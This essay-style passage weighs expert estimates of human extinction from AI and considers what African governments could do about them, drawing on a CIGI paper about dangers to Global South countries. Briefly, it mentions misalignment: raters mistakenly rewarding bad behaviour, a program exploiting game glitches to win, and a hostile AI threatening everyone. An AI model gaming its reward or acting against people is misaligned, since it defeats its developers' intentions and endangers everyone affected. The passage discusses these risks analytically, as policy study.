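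In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Who gives which estimate

Most recent estimates come from warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. AFP's *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) report what he and other researchers wrote. The table also includes sceptics' views.

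| Who | Position | View of extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads Alignment Science at Anthropic | Above 10% within a decade, but "low" risk from current models |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Computer scientist, formerly at Google | 10% is a reasonable estimate |
| Jacob Coxon | Former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | AI's builders believe it could happen by the end of the decade |
| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | Has no figure, but thinks humanity will need luck to avoid all the bad outcomes |
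| Richards and colleagues | Three academics in Montreal and a Google executive | "Extremely unlikely" |
| El Louadi | University of Tunis | A speculative hypothesis |

Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, said that Coxon's fear was common among her peers and that there was no viable scientific plan for dealing with AI that improves itself. Alex Turner, who left DeepMind in June, also said many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

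These people have seen models that the public has not, so their alarm is worth taking seriously, but it is poor evidence for any exact probability of extinction. They were replying to a viral post, and a colleague who put the risk at one in a million would have had less reason to reply. People who fear extinction are also more likely to seek jobs in AI safety. Commercial motives might explain why companies tolerate such warnings, but they don't explain well why someone would resign. The warnings reached African readers quickly. TechCentral published *'There are no adults in the room'* (2026) in South Africa on 11 September.

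The sceptics in the table give no figures, which is understandable if they think any figure would be invented. But "extremely unlikely" could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion, and a government should treat those risks very differently.

### Expected deaths in Africa

The difference is easiest to see in expected deaths, the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Africa has about 1.5 billion people.

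| Chance of human extinction | Expected deaths in Africa |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15 million |
| 0.01% | 150,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 150 |

These figures are a way to compare an unlikely disaster with ordinary ones. They are not forecasts, because extinction would either kill all 1.5 billion Africans or not happen. They also leave out future generations.

The last row comes from a comparison by Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that threatens the species. Even a sceptic's estimate of a 0.01% chance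 of extinction is a thousand times that limit.

Price's principle is a good answer to people who want governments to ignore extinction risk from AI. It is less useful for dividing a budget, because engineered pandemics and nuclear war would also deserve attention under it, and it doesn't settle how much each should get.

### Invented numbers and small effects

Sceptics can object that the 1% is invented, and so is the figure of 15 million deaths that depends on it. Price replies that risk managers often have to rely on rough expert judgements, and that doing nothing is also a choice. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's management aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers estimated the chance at about one in 100. The shuttle programme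 eventually lost two vehicles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

The example supports listening to worried experts, but those engineers had designed the part they expected to fail. No one has built a superintelligence, so no one has comparable knowledge of how one would behave. The thousandfold gap between the two estimates also shows how much insiders can disagree even about a machine that exists.

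The objection from tractability seems stronger to anyone deciding how to spend money. Spending on a huge risk is a bad use of funds if nobody can reduce it. Suppose an African government has $10 million, and that spending it on bed nets would save 2,000 lives. To save as many Africans in expectation, work on AI would have to lower the chance of extinction by 2,000 ÷ 1.5 billion, or about one in 750,000. That reduction looks easy to achieve, and counting people outside Africa would make the required reduction even smaller, but no one could ever tell whether the money had achieved it. A health ministry, by contrast, can count nets and malaria cases. A minister could therefore believe in a 1% risk of extinction and still sensibly choose the nets.

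### Whether Africa would be spared

The fullest argument that African countries should worry about future AI is *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It discusses systems that would match or surpass people at economically valuable work, and Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues expected such systems within five to ten years. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program in Nairobi, where Marie Victoire Iradukunda, then at Harvard, had also worked. Of their three co-authors, one was a student in Nairobi and the other two worked in Canada and England.

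They describe six dangers, and argue that weaknesses these countries already have would make most of them worse.

| Danger | Why Global South countries are exposed |
|---|---|
| Economic decline | Foreign companies hire their workers because they are cheap, and AI and robots may be cheaper |
| Deadlier wars | They already have many conflicts, and foreign powers supply the weapons |
| Lasting dictatorship | Courts, regulators and civil society groups are often too weak to resist |
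| Manipulation | People tend to trust AI more and have had less schooling |
| Cultural subordination | Models learn mainly from Western data and feedback |
| Mass death, possibly extinction | The paper gives no special reason, since a hostile AI would threaten everybody |

The argument about dictatorship is the most original. Rulers depend on soldiers and police who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and an obedient AI system would not refuse out of conscience or plot a coup. The worry is more than theoretical in Africa, where about 25 of 45 countries came under one-party or military rule between 1960 and 1980.

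The evidence on manipulation is thinner. One survey the paper cites found high trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa, but it covered only one African country, and the paper excludes China from the Global South. The paper's adult literacy figures, 66% in sub-Saharan Africa and 89% worldwide, come from the website of a safari company's foundation.

Abungu and colleagues base the sixth danger on misalignment. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want from an AI system, and the people who rate its answers may reward bad behaviour by mistake. The paper gives modest evidence for this, such as a program that won a game by exploiting glitches. The AI agents of 2026 provide better examples. Abungu and colleagues add that extinction would go against the care for future generations found in many communities of the Global South, which fits Behrens's account of African ethics.

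Their paper makes a strong case that Africa is unusually exposed to five dangers short of extinction. It also argues that extinction would include Africa, which is true by definition. It is harder to say how Africa would fare in a disaster that killed many people but not everyone. Africa's severe shortage of health workers would matter a great deal in an AI-assisted pandemic, which is one of the two main routes to extinction that Swoboda and colleagues describe. If digital networks collapsed, a family that grows its own food might do better than a family in London, at least until it needed imported medicine. Africa builds few frontier models, but that would not protect it from either disaster.

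### How much African governments could do

African governments have very little direct control over the companies that build these systems. Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* reports that 101 of the 109 most important machine learning models came from the United States, Western Europe or China, and only two came from the Global South, both from Egypt. The count is now old, but no African laboratory has since joined the leaders. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) asked whether Global South countries could influence how the world governs catastrophic AI risk.

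The 2024 paper acknowledges that national law has limits. If a government blocked a dangerous AI service, people could reach it through a virtual private network, and the data centres running it would probably be abroad. The paper therefore calls for countries to act while companies are still developing the technology. It recommends expert study groups on highly capable AI, national and regional policies that address it, and coalitions to put pressure on Western governments and the leading companies. It says this would make a significant difference, but it doesn't explain what a coalition could offer or withhold.

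In *Priorities for Africa*, written for the Stimson Center in Washington, Tombe and Kilungu argue that global governance alone is insufficient and put more weight on regional and national responses. That is good advice for surveillance or biased software, which a determined regulator can do something about, but such responses would do little against a superintelligence in California.

African countries hold more than a quarter of the votes in the United Nations General Assembly, and agreeing on a joint position there would cost them far less than $10 million. That low cost is the best reply to the objection that they have too little influence, since cheap action is worth taking even if it has only a small chance of working. But the General Assembly cannot force the United States or China to restrain their AI companies, so an African coalition would need at least one of those governments to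 want an agreement.
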